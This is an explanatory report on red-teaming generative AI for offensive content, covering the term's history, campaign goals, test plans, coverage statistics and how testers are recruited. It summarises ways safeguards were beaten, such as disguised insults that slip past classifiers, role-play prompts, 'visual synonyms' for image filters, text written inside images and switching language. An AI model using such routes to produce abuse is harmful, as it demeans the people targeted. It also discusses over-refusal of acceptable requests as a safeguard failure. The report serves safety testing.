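# Red-teaming generative AI for offensive content: goals, testers and the use of findings

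## What it means to red-team a model for offensive content

Red-teaming is organised adversarial testing in which people, or other AI models, try to make an AI system fail so that its developer can fix the failures or measure how often they happen. In red-teaming for offensive content, the people who do the work, called testers, try to get a generative model (one that produces text, images or speech) to insult, threaten, demean, stereotype or sexualise people. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies that have made red teams part of their responsible-AI work.

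### Why a chatbot can turn abusive

A language model learns to continue text by imitating an enormous amount of it, most of it written by people. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that a model that learns to mimic human conversation also picks up its toxic and biased parts. The team's chatbot, built at Facebook, had learned from 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion.

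Removing offensive text from the training data has limited benefit. A model trained without examples of abuse hasn't learned how to respond to it, and Xu and colleagues noticed that their models often copied the user's last message, so a model could repeat a user's slur. Blocking a list of offensive words misses sentences that demean someone using only innocent words.

Developers test models by running a fixed set of a few thousand nasty prompts against every new version and counting the bad replies. This is a reasonable way to compare versions, but it misses a great deal. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse such prompt sets. One pointed out that nobody can test every possible combination of text. Nineteen of the 22 worked with single prompts and single replies, whereas a persistent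 person watches the model's replies, then rephrases, changes the subject and comes back. Most existing sets are also in English, so they may miss abuse that depends on another language or culture.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by members of Microsoft's red team, argues that a fixed dataset can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. When a model gains a new ability, a person has to explore what can go wrong with it before anyone can write a test for it.

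### Where the word comes from

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) and Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, instead link the colour to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* launch event, Zenko said that the earliest public use he had found was in a columnist's 1963 account of a strange game at the Pentagon. In that game, a red team, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called his devil's advocates, started from the outcome of a decision about buying a bomber and worked backwards to how it was made. The phrase may well have originated in the United States, using a colour scheme that dates back to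 Prussia.

Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had teams probe classified systems as an attacker would. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) still used the term broadly, to cover attacks on computer networks, mock enemies in training exercises, and advisers whose job was to dispute a plan.

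Red-teaming has a narrower meaning in AI. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, gives a longer definition that includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws, so it covers offensive content. A 2023 US executive order used the same longer wording. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found this wording strikingly vague because it doesn't specify which behaviours to look for, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. The six real exercises they compared also varied widely in their goals and methods.

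Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming has become too narrow in AI, moving from questioning whether a project makes sense at all to looking for flaws in a finished model. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, objects in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* that people now use the term for every kind of AI testing, when red-teaming is only one phase of it. These complaints can both be right, but for offensive content, most of what testers do is the narrow job of finding outputs that break a rule.

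### Offensive content and dangerous instructions

Zhang and colleagues observe that some testers search for bugs and security holes, while others provoke racist, sexist or queerphobic text. Testers who examine what a model writes are also divided in a way that affects how they can work.

When a model explains how to make a pathogen, the harm comes later, if somebody follows the instructions. It depends heavily on whether the instructions are correct, which an expert can check. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes scientists doing work of this sort, evaluating how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

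An insult does its harm as soon as someone reads it, so testers have to judge whether the words demean somebody, not whether a recipe works. Reasonable people judge this differently depending on who they are, who is speaking to whom and what came before. Knowing what a phrase means helps, though it does not settle how bad the phrase is. Ahmad and colleagues count familiarity with regional politics and culture among the reasons for bringing in outside testers, and someone from the right place may recognise a coded slur that others miss.

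Easy cases may also be getting rarer. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who do this testing, reports one account that harmful content had become more subtle and implicit. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that choices about prompts, categories and metrics help to construct harmfulness, so it is not a fixed property that testers discover. This is a fair description of borderline cases, but it seems too strong for a slur aimed at a named person.

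### The rules and the safeguards

Since people differ on what is offensive, a developer has to set out its own judgements in a content policy, the written rules on what the model may and may not produce. The policy might, for example, forbid jokes that demean the followers of a religion but allow a history lesson that quotes propaganda against them.

A failure is an output that breaks the policy. An attempt is one prompt or conversation in which a tester tries to elicit a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a failure, so 30 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 15%. Either a person or a language model, called a judge model, reads the outputs and decides which attempts succeeded.

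The most visible safeguard is refusal, as when a model declines to write a demeaning joke. Models can also over-refuse, which means declining acceptable requests, such as a question about why a particular word offends people. Xu and colleagues point out that a bot would offend nobody if it said on every turn that it does not know how to respond, but people would not want to talk to it.

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels text as acceptable or not and can block it. In one set-up that Xu and colleagues tried, the classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it flagged either, the bot sent a stock answer beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say".

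Safety training, by contrast, changes the chatbot itself. The term covers any further training meant to make a model avoid harmful output. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people repeatedly choose the better of two answers. The developer uses those choices to train a preference model to score new answers. For example, it might score a calm reply to a furious user above an insult. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly, which makes the calm reply more likely.

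### Build it, break it, fix it

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) brought much of this together for offensive language, though it tested a classifier rather than a chatbot. It took its title and method from a secure programming contest. Other researchers had already adapted the contest for language software, with one team building a system and another writing examples to expose its faults. Dinan's group replaced the experts who looked for faults with crowdworkers, people who take paid tasks through an online platform, and retrained the system on the examples that got past it.

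They began with a classifier that had learned from about 115,000 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. On held-out comments of the same kind it looked good. Its F1 score for the offensive class was 83.4 out of 100. (F1 combines two things: how many of the offensive messages a classifier catches, and how many of the messages it flags really are offensive.)

In the next stage, breaking, each crowdworker had to write a message that they considered offensive and that the classifier would pass as safe. The researchers asked whether the message would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online" rather than imposing their own definition of offensive. Workers could earn up to five points per game, with two tries at each point so that they could learn from the classifier's output. The points did not affect their pay.

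The researchers collected 1,000 messages that got past the classifier, retrained it on them, and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to get past a classifier, and trained a second series of classifiers on those. The training data for both series also included nine harmless small-talk messages for every offensive one.

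| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' average score, out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Offensive messages containing profanity | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| F1 after training on ordinary offensive messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| F1 after training on all three adversarial rounds | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

Ordinary people got offensive messages past a classifier with a respectable test score nearly every time, because the comments in its test resembled its training data and their messages did not. Of the messages people wrote without trying to get past the classifier, 18.2% contained profanity. Messages written to get past it contained hardly any, and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. They also targeted protected groups more often, in 25 of 100 sampled messages compared with 16.

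Training on the same number of ordinary offensive messages did little to help the classifier against later rounds of attacks. Adversarial training worked much better, though the last row of the table somewhat overstates its benefit because the test messages came from the same three rounds as the training data. The workers' falling scores are better evidence because the workers were inventing new attacks against each retrained classifier.

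However, the final classifier did worse on the original Wikipedia comments, where its F1 dropped from 83.4 to 78.0. It caught slightly more of the offensive comments but also flagged more harmless ones, the classifier's equivalent of over-refusal. Nearly three in ten of the comments it flagged were harmless, about twice the original classifier's share.

Dinan and colleagues then changed the task. Workers now saw part of a friendly conversation and had to continue it with something offensive that would get past the toughest classifier so far. Their average score went back up to 2.89. They could now use the context to imply an insult without stating it. For example, one speaker mentions a love of reading, and the other answers that menus don't count. A classifier that could see the earlier turns and distinguish them from the new message reached an F1 of 66.4, against 59.0 for the same design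 without the earlier turns. Three rounds of repair had made the system robust to the attacks workers had been allowed to try, but it was more vulnerable again when they could use a new kind of attack.

### From the filter to the speaker

People wrote all the offensive messages in that study, and the model read them without generating any text. Dinan and colleagues suggested trying the same approach on models that generate text. The need for this was already clear, because attacks by users had led Microsoft to shut down its Tay chatbot.

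Xu and colleagues red-teamed a chatbot for offensive content in 2020. Crowdworkers chatted with the bot for 14 turns, keeping the conversation natural while trying to provoke it into saying something unacceptable. They marked each reply safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed what share of the population would agree. The researchers trained a new classifier on these conversations, and it protected the bot better than existing classifiers had.

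The loop of attack and repair stayed the same, but the tester's task changed. A tester beats a filter by writing a disguised offensive message, but beats a chatbot by getting the model to produce offensive words itself. This may take only an awkward question and some patience. Most later work follows this pattern. Of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 saw red-teaming as a search for whatever makes a model misbehave, and only two saw it as detecting a known kind of bad content.

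Developers organise the work into campaigns, each a bounded effort with a stated goal, a set of testers and a given version of a model. Ahmad and colleagues lay out the main steps at OpenAI, and with the judging and repair filled in a campaign runs roughly like this:

1. The developer decides what to test and on which version of the model.
2. It recruits testers who suit that goal and gives them instructions, access and a way to record what they find.
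3. The testers make their attempts.
4. People or judge models compare the outputs with the content policy.
5. The developer uses the failures to retrain the model, to build repeatable tests and to decide whether to release it.

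## Deciding what to test and on which version of the model

If a developer wants to know whether its chatbot ever abuses people, testers can follow their curiosity, and one abusive conversation counts as a result. If the developer wants to know how often this happens, testers have to keep the conditions constant and also count the attempts that produced no abuse.

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons why OpenAI brings in outside testers: to discover new risks, to stress-test safeguards, to add expertise and to get an independent assessment. Developers also red-team to measure a known failure or to collect training data, neither of which is on that list.

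### How the goal changes the campaign

When the goal is to discover unknown problems, narrow instructions hinder testers. In exploratory campaigns, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions. Testers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which few people would have thought to put on a checklist. An attack success rate from this kind of campaign means little, because testers attempt different things.

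A generative model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so one output proves very little and measuring a known failure takes repetition. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts that described people in everyday scenes without mentioning their gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures begin to show a tendency, such as making the boss male and the secretary female, although the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way if the split is close to even.

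Collecting training data can change what testers see and which model they test. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, showed crowdworkers two replies at every turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one, because a preference model learns from such pairs. They also directed 17,739 of their 38,961 attempts at the one model whose replies they needed for training. The other eleven models got between 1,151 and 3,081 attempts each. A campaign meant only to compare the models would have had no reason to test one so much more than the others.

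To test a fix, testers start from the failures that led to it and look for ways around it. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generator got past its safeguards against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect such work to make attacks more costly, but don't expect it ever to be finished. They also warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Tests for offensive content should therefore include acceptable requests that resemble the old failures, to check whether the repaired model wrongly refuses them.

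An independent view of a model depends on who chooses the questions as well as who does the testing. At OpenAI, internal teams generally set the first priorities, since they know the model's early results, and outside testers then narrow or widen them. This is practical, but the testing still starts from the developer's assumptions. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, discuss the complaint that in-house testing favours the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. They describe public exercises run with government bodies as an alternative. At one, held alongside a security conference in 2024, testers attacked office software under six categories from a NIST list of risks. The organisers also asked them to judge whether the categories were useful for red-teaming.

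### From a content policy to a test plan

A rule against hateful content is too broad for a tester to act on. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For offensive content, the answers are a kind of abuse, the people it targets and the user. The test plan also has to specify the form the abuse might take, the language and the medium.

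Microsoft's red team describes failures under a fixed set of headings, which it calls a threat-model ontology and which grew out of its work on more than 100 products. The gender-bias test fits them like this:

| Heading | Meaning | In the gender-bias test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A text-to-image generator |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate, hostile or not | An average user |
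| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of an attack, its methods and the exact steps | Prompts that describe people without giving their gender |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the failure possible | Bias in the model |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Pictures that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

Impact comes last in the table, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting the plan there and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. The first of their eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people use it. A small model that can't decode a disguised message doesn't need testing with disguised abuse. Any given model also carries more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing, since a slur might belong in a draft of a crime novel but is unlikely to belong in a summary of medical notes. Another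 lesson is that simple methods often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, so a plan can begin with what real users would try.

When testing for offensive content, it matters a great deal who is assumed to be using the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. This seems right when the user is the one harmed, but less clearly so when someone gets a model to write abuse to send to a third person. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, treats ordinary use, deliberate misuse and attempts to get past filters as separate scenarios.

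Ordinary use can be enough to produce stereotypes. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes an exercise run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in late 2024, which looked for cultural bias in four models' everyday answers. Campaign Asia reported that 86.1% of the bias incidents needed only one prompt. That is a share of the successful attempts, so it doesn't show how often the models failed, but it is a good reason not to fill a test plan with long, elaborate attacks. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), testers looked for data leaks from applications instead, so the two exercises' results don't form a trend.

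According to Ofcom, Snap wrote about a hundred descriptions of images that its terms of service and community guidelines prohibit, then asked outside hackers to try to obtain such images and paid them for each vulnerability they found. The descriptions make success easy to recognise, but they also make testers less likely to look for an offensive image that nobody at the company has imagined.

Testing in another language takes more than translating the English prompts. Ofcom cites a campaign by the safety company ActiveFence in seven languages, in which the Bengali testers used the phrases of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists hostile to Hindus. But Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, even though the later stages of training, which teach a model how to behave, had used only English.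 Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with less training text. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's spokesperson Ramiah warns that safeguards that look robust in English can fail when users switch language, script or slang. A developer with a tight budget might reasonably test lightly in Dutch, but has much less reason to in Khmer.

Safeguards that work in one medium may fail in another. Microsoft's testers found that a model accepting pictures and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when they wrote the instructions across an image. Video takes longer to test because reviewers must check both sound and picture. The law also restricts direct testing of some rules, notably those on sexual material involving children.

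### Open briefs and assigned targets

Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a very open brief. It asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation, offered a short list of example topics and left the rest to their creativity. Reviewers later labelled 1,000 of the attempts with up to two of 20 topic tags. The five commonest were:

1. discrimination and injustice
2. hate speech and offensive language
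3. violence and incitement
4. unethical behaviour without violence, such as lying or cheating
5. bullying and harassment

Self-harm, terrorism, animal abuse, child abuse and sexual exploitation were less common. The researchers had based their tags on existing taxonomies, content moderation guidelines and their 100 most harmful conversations, but the testers chose what to try, and many of their attempts had to be tagged "Other".

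The crowdworkers' data also had large gaps. The models had been trained partly on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that tried to misuse their coding ability. The data also contained no role-play attacks, although Anthropic's own staff found in informal tests that a model trained to be helpful and harmless would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions but said less to encourage creativity, and they admitted that they didn't know the right balance between guidance and creative freedom.

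Time limits make gaps in testing worse. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024, some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit. A large number of attempts can also hide a lack of variety. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template, changing only the group they wanted the model to insult and the first letter of the insult.

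The alternative is to tell each tester what to attack. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind by generating new instructions for every conversation. These specified up to five parameters: the rule to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), the kind of use to imitate, a topic, and the demographic group to target if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes. Testers chose the topic themselves, and the software filled in the rest at random. For example, a tester might be told to push moderately hard for hateful content about Hispanic women while appearing to use the chatbot for entertainment.

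In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 such conversations. There were 15 possible targets: four racial groups, three genders and eight combinations of race with male or female. Attempts were spread fairly evenly across them, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The researchers wanted members of each group to judge the outputs and couldn't recruit enough people from these three. Even coverage therefore depends on recruitment as well as on the instructions.

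Weidinger and colleagues then compared their conversations with Anthropic's, with those from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and with real conversations that users had flagged as bad. They took up to 4,000 from each source and used software to sort them by meaning into 20 clusters. Three clusters about hate or bias against groups of people together contain 51% of the STAR conversations, 15% of Anthropic's, 7% of DEF CON's and 6% of the flagged ones. DEF CON's testers had more often sought personal data, passwords and information about how the models were trained. Anthropic's largest cluster was requests for help with malicious acts, whereas discrimination was the most common of the reviewers' tags, so the results also depend on how the conversations are sorted.

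The comparison shows that testers focus on the subjects their instructions specify. It gives weaker evidence about which approach finds more kinds of failure, because the three campaigns used different models and the clusters group conversations by subject, whether or not the attack worked. On a map of all the conversations, STAR's were about as widely spread as the others, so its detailed instructions don't seem to have narrowed its coverage. But it tested only in English and named only race and gender, which leaves out abuse based on, say, disability or caste. The researchers also thought five parameters were about as many as a tester could keep in mind, and they expected some experts to find the instructions confining.

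Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open search with a taxonomy, and this looks like the best use of both. Some testers explore freely, and whatever they find goes on the list that other testers work through. With either method, the developer's choices limit what it can learn. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that even the wording of the instructions affects the success rate.

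### Which version to give the testers

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the testers were attacking. Feffer and colleagues begin their 2024 list of questions for planners by asking which version of the model will be tested, what further training it has had, which safeguards are in place and what stage of development it has reached. Ahmad and colleagues group the possible targets by four levels of access.

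The earliest version a developer can test is an unreleased model without safeguards. Testing it shows which problems the developer must address, in time to influence the first rounds of safety training. However, such a model is awkward to use, may not yet show abilities that later training brings out, and may need special preparation by the developer. A model that has learned from the open internet and has had no safety training may also need little provoking to produce offensive content, so testers' high success rate at this stage is almost no guide to how the eventual product will behave.

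At the next level, the unreleased model has some of its safeguards. It might be trained to refuse harmful requests but not yet have a safety classifier checking its replies. This is a good time to test refusals, because a classifier can hide the model's bad behavior. However, the version tested will differ from the one users eventually get, and the developer may change the model so much that the findings no longer apply.

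The third level is an unreleased model with safeguards both in the model and in the system around it. Testers see something close to the product while there is still time to fix it, so this is the natural version to test when deciding whether to release. This version may still lack measures that exist only in a live service, such as detecting users who keep generating abuse and closing their accounts.

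At the last level, testers use the complete, released product. This represents real conditions best, but users may already have run into the failures by then.

Testing both the model alone and the finished product can show where the protection comes from. Suppose the same attempts succeed 40% of the time against the model alone and 4% of the time once a classifier checks the replies. The classifier is then stopping nine out of ten failures, and anyone who gets past it will face a model that fails at the higher rate. Testing only the finished product would produce the 4% figure without showing how much the product depends on the classifier.

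### The coverage grid

Once the developer has chosen its targets, it can lay them out as a grid to estimate how long the testing will take. If the policy forbids five kinds of abuse and the developer wants to test each against eight groups of people in three languages, the grid has 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 cells. Ten attempts per cell makes 1,200 attempts. STAR's testers and annotators together spent 3,236 hours on 8,360 conversations, or about 23 minutes per conversation. At that pace, the full grid would take around 465 hours of work.

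Ten attempts per cell is a modest number. If the model fails 10% of the time in a given cell, ten attempts have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one failure. If all ten produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

If the budget covers only 300 attempts, the developer can spread them thinly across all the cells, test a quarter of the cells properly, or drop two of the languages.

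| Plan | Cells tested | Attempts per cell | Chance of seeing a 10% failure in a tested cell | Cells left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 attempts, full grid | 120 | 10 | 65% | 0 |
| 300 attempts, full grid | 120 | 2 or 3 | 23% | 0 |
| 300 attempts, a quarter of the cells | 30 | 10 | 65% | 90 |
| 300 attempts, one language | 40 | 7 or 8 | 55% | 80 |

A developer looking for unknown problems should spread its attempts across the whole grid. If every cell had a 10% failure rate, spreading them thinly would find failures in about 28 cells, while concentrating them on a quarter of the grid would find failures in only about 20. A developer that needs to know how bad a particular problem is should concentrate on fewer cells, because two or three attempts are too few to measure a cell's failure rate well. Three attempts without a failure rule out only rates above about 63%.

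Combining cells helps somewhat. If the 300 attempts are spread evenly, each of the eight groups gets 37 or 38 across all languages and kinds of abuse, compared with 150 in the full plan. For a group with a 20% failure rate, the margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points either way to about 13. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and ten near-copies of one idea provide much less information than ten different ideas.

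Totals can also hide what the developer is looking for. In STAR, the model was no more likely to produce hate speech about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testing race and gender separately could have missed this. Weidinger and colleagues note that to get reliable results for every combination of two parameters, the sample must grow with the product of the number of values each can take. Another parameter can be added without enlarging the sample only if it doesn't interact with the others, which is hard to know in advance.

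One compromise is to make two attempts in every cell, which uses 240 attempts, and spend the remaining 60 where failures appeared or where the harm would be worst. The developer should then estimate failure rates from the second batch alone, because including the early failures that led to a cell's selection would make it look worse than it is. If the developer drops a language instead, it should record that language's 40 cells as untested so that nobody mistakes the lack of failures for a good result.

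## Recruiting testers

A developer that wants to test its model for abuse in Tamil needs Tamil speakers, and may not employ any. It can draw on several kinds of tester, who differ in what they notice, what they cost and how free they are to report problems. Ahmad and colleagues write that the best mix of testers depends on the model and may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. OpenAI gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, while experience of misinformation and biased pictures mattered more for its DALL-E 3 image generator.

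The comparison below is rough, and one person can belong to several of these pools.

| Testers | Tend to find | Tend to miss | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Failures that take close knowledge of the model | Abuse nobody on the team has met | Salaries, but little extra per campaign | Low |
| Contractors | What their instructions ask for, in volume | Whatever the instructions leave out | Fees by the hour or task | Limited, since the client can stop the work |
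| Crowdworkers | What ordinary users might try | Abuse that takes special knowledge | Low per attempt, plus weeding out poor data | Moderate: outsiders working to the developer's brief |
| Subject experts | Coded or technical material in their field | Most things outside it | High, and few are available | High if they may publish |
| Speakers of a language | Slang, mixed languages, local insults | Abuse of communities they don't know | Low for Spanish, high for Yoruba | Depends on who hires them |
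| Members of targeted groups | Indirect insults and flattering stereotypes | Abuse of other groups | Slow recruitment and possible distress | Depends on who hires them |

### Inside or outside the company

A developer's own staff can start testing before anyone else, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest using them where legal problems or trade secrets rule out outside testers. Staff can also be inventive. Anthropic's employees thought of the role-play attacks that are missing from its crowdworkers' data.

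But colleagues on a team may have similar backgrounds. For *Organization Matters*, researchers interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, and 15 of them were men. One of the two women said it felt slightly uncomfortable when male colleagues presented work on detecting pornography, and much more normal when a woman presented the same material. Narrow instructions can also limit a team. A tester at a large social media company was in a group of four who each monitored a list of keywords, and their discussions never went beyond the lists.

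Zhang (2025) writes in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that testers from outsourcing companies typically work under structured guidelines. Working for another company doesn't make them independent. One outsourced tester in *Organization Matters* used a model to invent weather disasters. Managers first thought the results might attract people to the product, but then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. He concluded that they wanted the defenders to win. Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly because such testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This benefit depends on who can halt the work and whether testers may talk about it. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that non-disclosure agreements often keep the practice hidden.

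Recent documents suggest that developers do much of their testing for offensive content in-house and turn to outsiders mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video. The report mentions outside evaluators in connection with Google's framework for severe risks. According to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialist teams and other recruits from inside the company tested the image generator for hateful and sexual content, among other things. Google also has a group outside the model's development team run some evaluations and share only general findings with the developers, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test. This group has some independence from the developers but is still part of Google.

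OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as subjects of targeted red-teaming. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI again mentions expert and external testers when discussing those two fields. OpenAI may well use external testers for offensive content too, but it gives that work less prominence.

### Fifty people and 31,000 attempts

For Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming campaign, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They recruited 307 mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

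Only 115 of the 324 testers answered a demographic survey. Sixty were women, 54 were men and one was non-binary. Ninety-four were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic, though roughly one in five people in the United States is Hispanic. Nobody was under 25, and about two-thirds had a college degree, around twice the national share. Ganguli and colleagues describe white people as slightly over-represented, which is fair, but having only one Hispanic respondent is more worrying in a campaign that included racist abuse. The 209 people who didn't answer may have had different demographics. Since the researchers collected the data anonymously, they couldn't check whether a tester's background affected what the tester tried or how well it worked.

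About 50 people, or 15% of the testers, made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts. They averaged about 620 attempts each, while the other testers averaged about 28.

This concentration narrows the range of the data, because most of it reflects what fifty people thought to try. Those fifty may not have been the most thoughtful testers. Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing more tasks, so the most prolific could be those who found the quickest routine, such as reusing one template with different groups.

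Having a few testers make many attempts each also makes the success rate less certain than the number of attempts suggests. Suppose 5% of the variation in success comes from differences between testers. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is that 5%. For fifty people making 620 attempts each, the divisor is about 32, so the developer learns as much about testers in general from their 31,000 attempts as from 970 independent ones. If a thousand people made 31 attempts each, the divisor would be 2.5 and the same total would be equivalent to 12,400 independent attempts.

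Relying on a few testers can also skew a model trained on their attempts. If the attempts used to train Anthropic's preference model came mostly from a small group, as the rest did, a few dozen people largely decided what it treated as harmful.

The comparison between Anthropic's models was more reliable. The researchers assigned testers to models at random, so a prolific tester was likely to test several of them. When they reanalysed the results to account for the most prolific testers and differences in skill, their main findings didn't change significantly.

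Limiting the number of attempts per person would spread the work, but it would also exclude people who had become good at it. Ganguli and colleagues found that some testers were much more effective than others, and Zhang notes that crowdworkers can build knowledge over time. A limit makes most sense when the goal is to measure a failure rate. In an open search for new problems, the developer should keep its best testers and recruit others alongside them.

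### Speaking the language

Testers are hardest to recruit for some of the languages that are tested least. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that qualified testers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Automatically generated prompts can make up for some of the shortage, but the study still describes human review as the best standard wherever cultural and linguistic nuance is essential.

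Even in widely spoken European languages, the number of testers can be small. For *RedVox* (2026), a study of models that process speech, 52 researchers from seven institutions volunteered as testers. Eighteen worked in English, ten in German, nine in Italian, eight in French and eight in Spanish, with one person working in two languages. All were native speakers except some of those working in English. Groups of this size can find failures that English testing misses, but eight Spanish testers may know very little about regional usage, such as the insults teenagers use in Lima.

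Testers may need to mix languages the way local people do, not just be fluent in one at a time. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that people in Singapore use English, Singlish (the local form of English), Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and often switch between them. To test *LionGuard 2* (2025), a safety classifier for Singapore, researchers recruited native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil to write 391 messages. After a briefing, each had to write at least 30 and could mix in other languages, slang and the names of local people and places. The classifier judged only about 71% of the messages correctly. The researchers attributed its middling performance in Tamil to a shortage of Tamil training data.

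Large developers can cover many more languages, though not in much depth. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Many of those languages probably had only a few testers, who could spot a glaring failure but couldn't measure how often it happened.

A list of languages also leaves out differences within each language. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and others in which language models attached more negative stereotypes and less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard American English. A campaign could have many English-speaking testers and still miss this bias if none of them used the dialect.

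### Matching people to the target

In their STAR campaign, Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge conversations involving medical rules and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs. They regard lived experience as a comparable form of expertise and tested whether it made a difference.

Half the testers who tried to make the model attack a particular group belonged to that group. Members of the group normally judged the results, but the researchers deliberately sent some conversations to outsiders. Of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, members of the targeted group alone rated 59%, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated 17%.

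| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that found hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Ratings that found stereotyping | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attempts that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attempts that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

(The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if membership made no difference.)

Across both rules combined, members found a failure in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%. The paper's main text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables don't support that figure.

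The evidence for matching raters is therefore much better than that for matching testers, and it comes mainly from hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues expected members of a group to write more realistic attacks because they would know the stereotypes that real bigots use. A success rate doesn't really test this, because a clumsy attack counts the same as a realistic one if both work.

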